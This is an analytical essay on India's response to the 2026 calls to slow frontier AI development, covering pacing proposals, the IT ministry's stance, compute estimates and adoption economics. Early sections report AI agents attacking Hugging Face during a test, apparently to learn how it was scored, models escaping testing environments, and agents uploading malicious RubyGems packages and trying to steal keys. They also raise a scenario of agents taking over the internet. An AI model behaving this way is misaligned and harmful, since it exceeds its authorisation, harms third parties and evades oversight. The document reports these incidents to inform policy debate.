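# India's response to the 2026 calls to slow AI development

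## The September 2026 calls to slow AI, and where India stood

In September 2026 the heads of the leading Western AI companies called for slower development of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them. India has very many AI users but no frontier developer, and its government answered that it had no reason to pause. Commentators in India and elsewhere in Asia then argued over whether that answer was enough.

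Much of the argument depends on terms that people use loosely. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast companies develop more capable frontier models. A pause is the strictest form of slowdown, a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI development. A pacing agreement, made by companies or states, sets conditions or waiting periods for building stronger models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, set off the September debate by asking for a slowdown, but he rejected a pause.

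### What led to the calls

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which began from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Each generation of AI systems would then help build the next, and the signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and there was not yet a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

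In the same month, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. These agents were taking a test of their cybersecurity skills, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of testing environments and into real computer systems without authorisation, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

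That headline referred to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. MPR News reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The posts contained an insider's warning but no new technical evidence.

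Three days later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that AI agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages on 11 May to RubyGems, a public code library for the programming language Ruby. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys, and the three investigators could not tell whether they had succeeded. RubyGems' maintainers had to suspend new account registrations, as Kovacs (2026) noted in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*. Kitts and colleagues inferred the link to OpenAI from the packages that the agents had left in public view, and had no access to the agents' recorded reasoning. OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks had been benign, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. The investigators also believed that the agents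 had been doing ordinary web look-ups, so the reply does little to answer the worry that an attack can grow out of a harmless task, which makes it harder to foresee than one that somebody orders.

### What the company heads proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly, he wrote, because it was helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost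 of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He presented this as a worry rather than a calculation, and readers who doubt the timescale have less reason to share his urgency.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access of the kind that its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
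2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The outside evaluators matter to the other two steps because competitors have little reason to rely on a promise to go slowly if they cannot check it. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building but take enough time to align their models (train them to behave as intended) and add safeguards, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

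Amodei saw little sense in a pause when people asked for one in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, so the extra time would have been wasted. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which gives researchers something to study. He thought that even one or two additional years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used them for alignment work.

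Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported the proposal, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reported. Altman described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (14 September 2026). Agreement among rivals was new, but it did not commit any of them to a date or a limit.

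On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit, the most concrete addition, would require a company that finishes a model that advances the frontier to wait before using it in research on the next one. This would interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up the development of its successor, but the company could still use the new model for other work. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.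 Amodei said the company might lengthen it over time.

Anthropic had also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. If he is right, a company acting alone can delay only briefly without falling behind, and the July signatories had given this reason for wanting governments involved.

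Some critics thought the plan asked for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But Mowshowitz rejected the strategy behind Amodei's essay, in which Anthropic stays at the front of the field so that others will copy its safety practices, because this also draws its rivals into a faster race and because he considered even the best current practices "woefully inadequate".

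Amodei continued to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. The first is close to the Trump administration's reason for resisting a slowdown.

### Why Washington resisted

President Trump responded the day after the September essay, during a visit to Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), another Associated Press story, reported that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising things that would not happen. He also argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. Mike Johnson,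 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took a milder position. He wanted "some guardrails" and a prompt meeting with the industry's leaders, but he too regarded losing America's lead as a threat to national security.

Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the administration's allies also dismissed the executives' fears as overblown or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest has some basis, since rules that a rich company can easily meet may keep smaller rivals out, and Anthropic listed its shares less than two weeks before the November essay. But self-interest does not explain why more than a thousand employees signed the July letter, or why Coxon gave up his job. With Congress divided, Garekar judged major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

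On 14 September Trump denied that he was playing down the risk. Later that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The White House did accept some safety measures. When Xi visited in September, it agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and on 29 September Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary safety pact, the White House accord. But the administration refused any step that it thought would make the United States lose its lead.

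### India before the calls

India came to this dispute mainly as a user of other countries' models. By early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic counted it as their second-largest market. Its software services industry employs more than five million people, who write and maintain programs largely for foreign clients. Programming is among the tasks at which frontier models have improved most. Indian developers also train their own models, many for Indian languages. The government supports this work through the IndiaAI Mission, which funds computing power, datasets, models, applications and training, but the results are modest compared with the leading American and Chinese systems.

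India played a larger part in diplomacy. The series of government AI summits began in November 2023, when Britain invited ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park to discuss the possibility of catastrophic harm from frontier models. In Seoul in May 2024, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments. France, with India as co-chair, widened the agenda to include investment and adoption in Paris in February 2025. India went further in that direction in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the series in a developing country. The programme focused mainly on practical uses of AI in health, farming and education, and on wider access to computing power for poorer countries, though safety remained on the agenda. Seven months later, the American executives again raised the possibility of catastrophic harm.

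The proposals did not suit India well. India has no frontier AI company that could join the industry agreement in Amodei's second step. As a democracy, it could take part in the third step, which was to try coordinating with authoritarian states, but that part of the essay was mainly about relations between the United States and China.

### Three separate questions

For India, "should AI slow down?" contains three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Much of the Indian commentary treats them as one.

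Whether India should slow its own work depends on how close that work is to the frontier. Amodei's waiting period would begin when a company finishes a model that advances the frontier, so a developer far behind would have no model to hold back. The IT ministry, which runs national AI policy, said that India had no reason to pause because it was not building such models. That reasoning might no longer hold if an Indian developer caught up, or if a future agreement set a low threshold, for example one based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

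India's lack of frontier models has little bearing on whether it should support a slowdown by others, since a country can have a strong interest in how others build a technology it imports. A slowdown could benefit India because failures in American laboratories can affect Indian computers, and slower development would give Indian workers and regulators longer to adjust. But Indian hospitals, schools and companies would wait longer for better tools, and an agreement among the few countries that build frontier models might protect their lead and leave India to accept terms it had no part in writing. Whether India should support a slowdown depends on how likely serious harm is, how much the extra time would improve safety, and whether India would have a say in the rules.

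Whatever New Delhi thinks of a slowdown, India still has to decide how to prepare for harm from models built elsewhere. When RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts in May, the halt affected programmers in Bengaluru as well as in San Francisco, and no Indian decision about Indian models could have prevented it. Preparation includes testing foreign models before banks or ministries rely on them, having somewhere to report incidents, and knowing what to do if a supplier fails or withdraws. India would need to do this work even if a pacing agreement succeeded, because stronger models would still arrive. Amodei wrote that "progress will still seem fast" at the slower pace he was proposing.

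## The IT ministry's refusal to pause

On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's first essay, unnamed IT ministry officials told the Press Trust of India, the country's main news agency, that India saw no reason to slow its AI work. In the agency's story, published in the national business newspaper Business Standard as *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), the officials said the problem lay in developing frontier models and India was "not at the frontier end of it". They said India had never necessarily intended to build such models and wanted applications and models that would work for its own people.

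The IT ministry said it was concerned about safety and was tightening the existing rules on reporting AI incidents. But it did not think this concern obliged India to pause "any of our research".

Officials made these remarks to a reporter, and no minister attached their name to them. The reporter asked whether India was considering slowing the pace of AI, so the officials spoke about India's own work. It would be unfair to read their answer as a full account of India's views on a slowdown.

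### The argument in steps

The officials' reasoning comes to this:

1. The danger behind the calls for a slowdown comes from the development of frontier models.
2. India does not develop frontier models.
3. A country has reason to pause its AI research only if that research adds to the danger.
4. So India has no reason to pause its AI research.

The officials' conclusion depends on the principle that a country need pause only research that adds to the danger, though they never stated it. Most supporters of a slowdown would probably accept this principle. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would apply only to companies that advance the frontier, so he and the ministry hardly disagreed about India's own research.

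A week later, Sweta Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (Business Standard, 2026) added a second argument, that slowing down could delay India's efforts to build capabilities "that are still emerging". This gave India a reason to continue, whereas the officials had said that it lacked a reason to stop. Kumari's reason would still apply if an Indian company reached the frontier, because India would still lose something by pausing.

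Kumari's argument also has a weakness that the ministry's does not. Any developer behind the leader, including a Chinese or American company a few months behind, can say that a pause would delay capabilities it is still building. If that were enough for an exemption, a slowdown would bind only the leading company. India's case for an exemption therefore depends on how far behind it is and what its developers are building.

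### What a pause would stop

The IndiaAI Mission supports much of the work that a pause could affect. The government gave it a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees), the state broadcaster News On AIR reported in March 2026. In July the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, reported its progress in a written reply to Parliament. According to the news agency ANI's account of the reply, *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian AI models. Twelve were for large language models and eight for small ones, which usually serve a narrower purpose such as healthcare. The mission was supporting 237 projects in total, had 15 approved suppliers of computing power, and had approved 9.318 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the type of chip on which developers train most AI models.

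Business Standard's analysis repeated these figures but described the hours as "allocated". The minister had said "sanctioned", which means only that officials had approved the hours, and the projects may not have used them all. The 20 models are proposals that the government picked for support, and some are much further along than others. The programme has grown since March, when News On AIR counted 190 projects, of which 78 belonged to government bodies, 46 to startups and small firms, and 27 to researchers.

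How much of this work a pause would stop depends on what it covers. A pause on training models that advance the frontier would probably stop nothing in India. A pause on all new general-purpose language models would halt most of the 12 large-model projects, though hospitals and ministries could keep using their existing models. The officials spoke of a pause on "any of our research", which would also halt speech recognition, medical tools and the 62 prototypes that came out of the mission's competitions. No American executive had proposed anything so broad. The officials were rejecting the version that is easiest to reject. A rule covering large general-purpose models, whether or not they lead the field, is a harder case for India.

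### Sarvam's models

The best-known Indian models come from Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, it presented a 30-billion-parameter model for live conversation and a 105-billion-parameter model for complex reasoning. *Sarvam AI Unveils Indigenous Multilingual Foundation Models at India AI Impact Summit*, a page on the government's India Science, Technology and Innovation Portal, confirms both sizes. Anyone may download the models. In *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company wrote that it had trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on computing power from the IndiaAI Mission.

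Official and company accounts differ a little on the support that Sarvam received. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a release from the government's Press Information Bureau, named Sarvam as one of 12 organisations that the mission had selected to build models, and put the financial and computing support for Sarvam at 246.72 crore rupees (about 2.5 billion). Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder, said in November that the government had not paid Sarvam directly. He said that the mission had given about 20 startups access to GPUs at a 40% discount and had paid the subsidy to the companies that rent out the chips, according to Kanchwala in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. The two accounts are consistent if the official sum is mostly the value of the discounted computing.

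Sarvam designed its models for Indian users, and its own tests suggest that it succeeded. The company translated 110 English prompts into India's 22 officially listed languages, each in its native script and in the Latin letters that people often use in messages. It then had Google's Gemini 3 compare pairs of answers from different models. Sarvam's larger model won about 90% of the comparisons. It did less well on general ability. In April the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 18 points on a combined index of intelligence, against 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable model of similar size. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) also recorded a score of 1.5% on a hard test of programming and command-line work, where another model of similar size, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 20.5%. This kind of skill made the agents in the Hugging Face attack dangerous.

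Sarvam released an improved version of the larger model on 22 November and compared it with "Flash-Lite" models, the lighter, cheaper versions that bigger developers sell alongside their best ones. This comparison is useful evidence for the ministry because Sarvam had a strong incentive to present its model favourably and still chose to compete in the budget class.

### Chariot-1

The IT ministry's senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, launched the Chariot-1 models in New Delhi on 26 November. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, another company in the mission, built a language model and a system that turns text into speech in English and ten Indian languages. Sarvam's models, also built from scratch under the mission, had appeared nine months earlier, and the mission had released two others on 4 November, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Some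 coverage nevertheless presented the Chariot-1 models as India's first built from scratch under the mission.

Chariot-1 is small. According to Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026), its three versions have 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters, and the smallest can run on a phone. Most of the research behind it aims to do more with little computing power. One method, IndicShift, handles the many scripts of Indian languages. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and needs more computing power when a text breaks into more of them. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, so that the model can use what the languages have in common. According to the ministry's statement, as reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models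 under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), it needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's system. With the same computing power, the model also performed 5% to 8% better in Indian languages. A second method trains all three sizes together, which is 62% faster than training them one after another.

The ministry's argument is plainly right for projects like the shared alphabet for India's scripts, because it is hard to see how stopping that work would make the world safer.

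### How far India is from the frontier

Training compute gives a rough measure of the distance. The author's calculations below rest on the generous assumption that every GPU hour the mission had sanctioned by July was on a chip as fast as Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in large training runs lose more than half of that speed waiting for data and for one another, so it is reasonable to assume they run at 40% of it.

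9.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

All 237 projects share this total. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the mission's chips are likely to be slower and many projects run or adapt existing models instead of training new ones.

For a single model, researchers use a different rule of thumb: training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Two process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. Sarvam's models use a mixture-of-experts design, so each token passes through only part of the network, and only the parameters in that part count as active. Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters, but only 10.3 billion are active for any one token, according to Sarvam AI's accompanying technical description. The company trained it on 12 trillion tokens.

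6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a minimum because it leaves out the later stages of training. On the same assumptions about chips, the run would have taken about 515,000 GPU hours, or between 5% and 6% of the total the mission had sanctioned, which is a plausible share for its best-known project.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Sarvam's 105-billion model |
|---|---|---|
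| Sarvam's 30-billion model | 2.3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Sarvam's 105-billion model | 7.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 13 |
| All the IndiaAI Mission's sanctioned hours | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 18 |
| California's threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 135 |
| Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 670 |

The research group Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest training run it knew of in July 2026. That run took about 37 times as much computing as the mission had sanctioned for all its projects. Epoch AI also found that the computing used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap between Sarvam's model and Grok 4 equals about four years of growth.

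Newer information makes the gap look smaller. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong dated 5 December, relayed a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them considerably less. Another user pointed out that the strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them. Even so, some models that advanced the frontier this year apparently took no more than about seven or eight times the Indian total. Sarvam's model still used at most a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

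Comparing compute also overstates how far India's models lag in ability, because training methods have improved so much. In Sarvam's own comparison, its larger model scored 78.7% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released only nine months earlier, scored 75.4%. Artificial Analysis's broader index is a better guide to overall ability, and Sarvam trailed even models of similar size on it.

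The premise that Indian models are behind is correct for both compute and general ability, and neither the Anthropic figure nor the science test is nearly enough to show otherwise.

### Whether the distance will last

The officials said in September that India did not "necessarily" intend to build frontier models. The government's own economists had said something similar eight months earlier, before the American executives called for a slowdown, so the officials did not invent this position to avoid an awkward question. The Economic Survey 2025–26, the finance ministry's yearly assessment, warned that India lacked the chips, capital and energy to copy the huge models of richer countries. It recommended smaller systems for particular sectors such as health and farming, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Economic Survey Urges Reality Check on India's AI Strategy*.

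But some developers that the mission supports want more than this. At the end of July, Sarvam announced that it was training a model with more than a trillion parameters and expected to finish within six months. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company wanted the model to rival the systems of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and to compete in coding, cybersecurity and scientific research. The government has also funded a project of similar scale. Entrepreneur reported that the mission's largest grant to a model developer, 988.6 crore rupees, went to BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, for a model of up to a trillion parameters.

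A trillion parameters alone would not put India at the frontier. If a tenth of them were active for each token, as in Sarvam's current model, and the company trained on 16 trillion tokens, as it did for its 30-billion-parameter model, the run would take about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly a tenth of the Anthropic ceiling, but only just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that threshold, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. An international agreement that adopted the EU threshold could therefore cover the next generation of Indian models while they were still far behind the best American ones.

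India may also have more computing capacity to catch up than the sanctioned hours indicate. News On AIR reported in March that the mission's shared pool had more than 38,000 GPUs. If all of them ran at the H100 rate assumed above, they would use up the 9.3 million sanctioned hours in about ten days. In eleven weeks they could perform 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic used no more than that for most of its 2026 models.

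In practice, India could not immediately combine its chips for a frontier training run. They are of different kinds and come from several suppliers, whereas such a run needs thousands of tightly connected chips. A developer also needs data, experienced researchers, and computing power for the many experiments that precede the final run. Other projects would have to wait their turn for the chips. But the figures suggest that India is behind the frontier partly because of how it chooses to divide its chips, and a later government could choose differently.

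### Does the conclusion follow?

The officials' first premise, that the danger lies in frontier models, is less secure than their second, even while India stays behind. Weaker models can do harm too. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The frontier moves so fast that a model can be well behind it and still do things that would have been alarming two years earlier.

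This does not show that India should pause. Sarvam's current model scored 1.5% on command-line work, so it is unlikely to be much use to an attacker. But Sarvam wants its next model to be good at cybersecurity, and it has so far let anyone download its main language models. Sarvam has trained these models to refuse harmful requests, using examples of risks specific to India, but people who download them can train them to stop refusing. A developer in this position should test for dangerous skills before release, even if its models are far behind the frontier. The ministry could have asked for such tests in September without slowing anyone's research.

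The larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't settle whether American and Chinese companies should continue their work. Small island states emit very little carbon dioxide, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them from asking large emitters to cut back. India's position could make a slowdown easier to support, since one limited to the frontier would require Indian developers to give up little or nothing.

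A defender of the ministry could reply that silence was sensible in September. No government had proposed a draft agreement, and the American president opposed the idea. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so an agreement that those two countries refused would slow AI development very little, whatever India said. Supporting one might also have irritated Washington, and India needs American chips. Lan (2026), a Chinese foreign-policy scholar, noted in the opinion article *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* that even India's first national AI supercomputer uses them.

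The defender could add that India had good reason to be wary of the terms of a slowdown. Regulators like compute thresholds because they are easy to state, but a fixed threshold covers more developers as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's dataset contained no model above 10²⁶ FLOP until February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027. If India had endorsed a slowdown before anyone had settled the threshold, it might have helped to write a rule that later held back Sarvam or BharatGen as India tried to catch up.

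This justifies saying little for a few weeks but not indefinitely, because a country that worries about the terms of an agreement has to tell the people drafting it. Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, gave India something definite to comment on. India could ask for a threshold that rises with the frontier, or for one based on dangerous abilities instead of compute. It might have to ask soon. If frontier models need no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as backslashN pointed out, agreements that depend on monitoring the largest collections of chips will miss smaller ones that are large enough to train them. Negotiators would then want to include countries with tens of thousands of GPUs, such as India.

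## The Channel NewsAsia analysis: adoption and jobs before the frontier

Ten days after the IT ministry's officials spoke, the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA) published an analysis, *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026). In it, analysts also said that India was not yet pushing the AI frontier. They said wider adoption and its consequences were therefore a more immediate concern for the country than the existential danger behind the calls for a slowdown.

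The analysts made a stronger claim than the officials, who had cited India's distance from the frontier to explain why it need not stop its research. The analysts used that distance to argue what India should worry about first. But they ranked the concerns by urgency, and a later problem can still be larger. On the same day, Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argued, to the contrary, that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

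Several prominent Indians share the analysts' priorities. Amitabh Kant, a former head of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, argued in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* that the country could become an AI power without the world's biggest models by using AI in healthcare, education, manufacturing and cities. Whether they are right depends on how much India can gain from adoption and whether it can manage the consequences while others build frontier models.

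### What adoption could add to growth

NITI Aayog made an official estimate of the gains in September 2025, with the consultancy McKinsey. India's economy, worth about $3.6 trillion in 2024, would reach $6.6 trillion by 2035 at its current growth rate of 5.7% a year, or $8.3 trillion at the 8% the government wants. According to NITI Aayog's report, *AI for Viksit Bharat* ("developed India"), wider use of AI across industries could supply 30% to 35% of the $1.7 trillion difference, or $500–600 billion. AI in research and development could supply another 20% to 30%, and new technology services 15% to 20%.

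The adoption gain alone would raise annual growth from 5.7% to about 6.4%. This would be a large effect for one technology, but most of the extra growth India needs would still have to come from other sources.

The estimate covers 16 sectors, about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities, and it counts robots as AI. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much of each sector's work AI could take over by 2035, allowing for wages, costs and the time that firms need to adopt it.
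2. Apply these rates to the 2022 workforce, to find how many workers AI would free.
3. Add the freed workers back to the same sector as if they were new recruits, each producing as much as a worker there produced in 2022. NITI Aayog allowed for a reduction of up to 20% at this point.
4. Convert the larger output into a growth rate and project it to 2035.

A made-up example shows how much the result depends on the third step. Suppose 100 workers in a sector each produce goods worth 500,000 rupees a year, or 50 million rupees in all, and AI takes over a tenth of their work. Under the method, the ten freed workers take new jobs in the sector, and output rises to 55 million rupees. If only five of them found such jobs, output would rise to 52.5 million. If none did, output would stay at 50 million, with ten fewer workers.

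So the estimated gain depends entirely on displaced workers finding equally productive work in the same sector. If only half of them did, it would shrink from $500–600 billion to roughly $250–300 billion. Firms that save on wages might offset some of the loss by cutting prices or investing, which creates demand elsewhere. But a bank clerk who ends up delivering parcels will usually produce less than before.

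This matters for the CNA analysts' argument, which paired adoption with its consequences. Under NITI Aayog's method, India cannot pursue growth first and address job losses later, because the growth comes from the work that displaced workers go on to do.

### How far adoption has got

NITI Aayog acknowledged that India had been slow to adopt AI, and assumed that better digital infrastructure would speed it up. There is little evidence on how Indian firms use AI now. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the Economic Survey 2025–26 cited a McKinsey survey in which 88% of firms worldwide reported using AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, though only a small share had fully integrated it. A worldwide figure is weak evidence about small Indian firms. India is also the second-largest market for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that is not much better as evidence, since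 a country of 1.4 billion people can have many chatbot users even if very few of its factories have changed how they work.

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, made a sharper objection at a technology conference in November. He said that enthusiasm for ChatGPT was no measure of success, according to Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026). He also said that India now exports data and imports intelligence, much as it exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth when it was a colony. Raghavan has an interest in this view because he sells a domestic alternative. But he is right that the number of users does not show who earns the money, and NITI Aayog's estimate does not settle that either.

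The obstacles to deeper use are mostly ordinary. NITI Aayog found that most Indian banks still ran on bulky old core systems, and that connecting AI tools to them often meant extensive rework and delays of several years. Smaller banks might lack the computing power and specialists to do it at all. The Pioneer's *Three tests for India's AI future* similarly argued that hospitals, courts and factories, which could once leave software to an IT department, now need people on staff who understand AI.

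India has many people who know how to install software in large organisations, but they work mainly for foreign clients. At the ten largest listed IT services firms, foreign-currency earnings made up 95.5% of the Indian parent companies' sales in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). A small manufacturer in India can rarely pay what an American bank pays for the same engineer.

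One possible remedy is for the state to build infrastructure that small firms cannot. Hindustan Times' *Lessons for India from the Nvidia saga, and the AI race* (2026), an opinion article, used the example of UPI, the public system for instant payments. Banks and technology companies compete to offer payment services on UPI without having had to build the underlying network. Shared AI infrastructure might lower costs in the same way, but it would not by itself rebuild a bank's old systems or train a hospital's staff. Payments are also an easier case because every user needs nearly the same thing.

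### The Economic Survey's case against scale

The Economic Survey supplies much of the economic reasoning behind the view that India should put adoption first. It warned that India is short of chips, capital and energy, and it compared two ways of developing AI. In the United States and parts of Europe, private investors have put vast sums into a few frontier developers and their data centres, and hope that uses will follow. The Survey preferred to start from uses in particular sectors and build systems to fit them. Such systems need less capital, raise productivity sooner and spread more easily to small firms and poorer regions, and they create more jobs when people check what the AI does.

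An essay in a collection from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, reached a similar conclusion about hardware. It recommended that India give up the idea of a "sovereignty moonshot" in computing and look for bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as the packaging and testing of processors, where other countries could come to depend on Indian factories.

The Survey argued against simply buying foreign AI and called passive consumption the riskiest position of all. That is closer to Raghavan's view than to one that measures adoption by ChatGPT subscriptions. The Survey also said that most of the value from Indian data should stay in the country, and noted that only 2% of the world's startups that prepare training data were Indian.

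The Survey and NITI Aayog differ on the speed of adoption. NITI Aayog's larger numbers depend on sectors adopting AI earlier than they otherwise would. The Survey considered late adoption an advantage because early adopters had committed to expensive, energy-intensive systems while capital was cheap, and India could learn from their mistakes. If the Survey is right, a slower frontier would cost India less than NITI Aayog's figures imply. A hospital that waits a year may buy a cheaper and better system, but its patients go without it for that year, and waiting is an advantage only while others adopt first.

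The Survey predicted that AI would gradually change the mix of tasks in most occupations, and it rejected the idea of immediate job losses across the whole economy. It was published in January, eight months before Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. The software industry is the best place to check whether the prediction still holds.

### Software exports

The Reserve Bank of India's annual survey of software exporters put their exports at $204.7 billion in 2024–25, up 7.3% from the year before. The total rose 8.2% to $221.4 billion in 2025–26, as IANS's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026) reported. Only 2,363 of the 7,569 companies the bank approached replied, but they included most of the large ones and accounted for about 89% of the estimated exports.

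Other measures show different totals and faster growth. The industry body Nasscom counts technology exports more broadly, and the Reserve Bank publishes a separate figure in its balance of payments data.

| Measure | 2025–26 exports | Growth over 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank survey | $221.4 billion | 8.2% |
| The same survey, with sales by Indian companies' foreign affiliates | $239.3 billion | 9.5% |
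| Reserve Bank balance of payments | $203.7 billion | 12.8% |
| Nasscom, all technology exports | $264.4 billion | 13.3% |

On any of these measures the industry grew well in the year to March 2026, and it matters a great deal to the economy. India exported $863.1 billion of goods and services that year, including $421.3 billion of services, according to Republic World's *Services Sector Led India's Export Of $863 Bn In FY26*. Software therefore made up about half of services exports and about a quarter of all exports.

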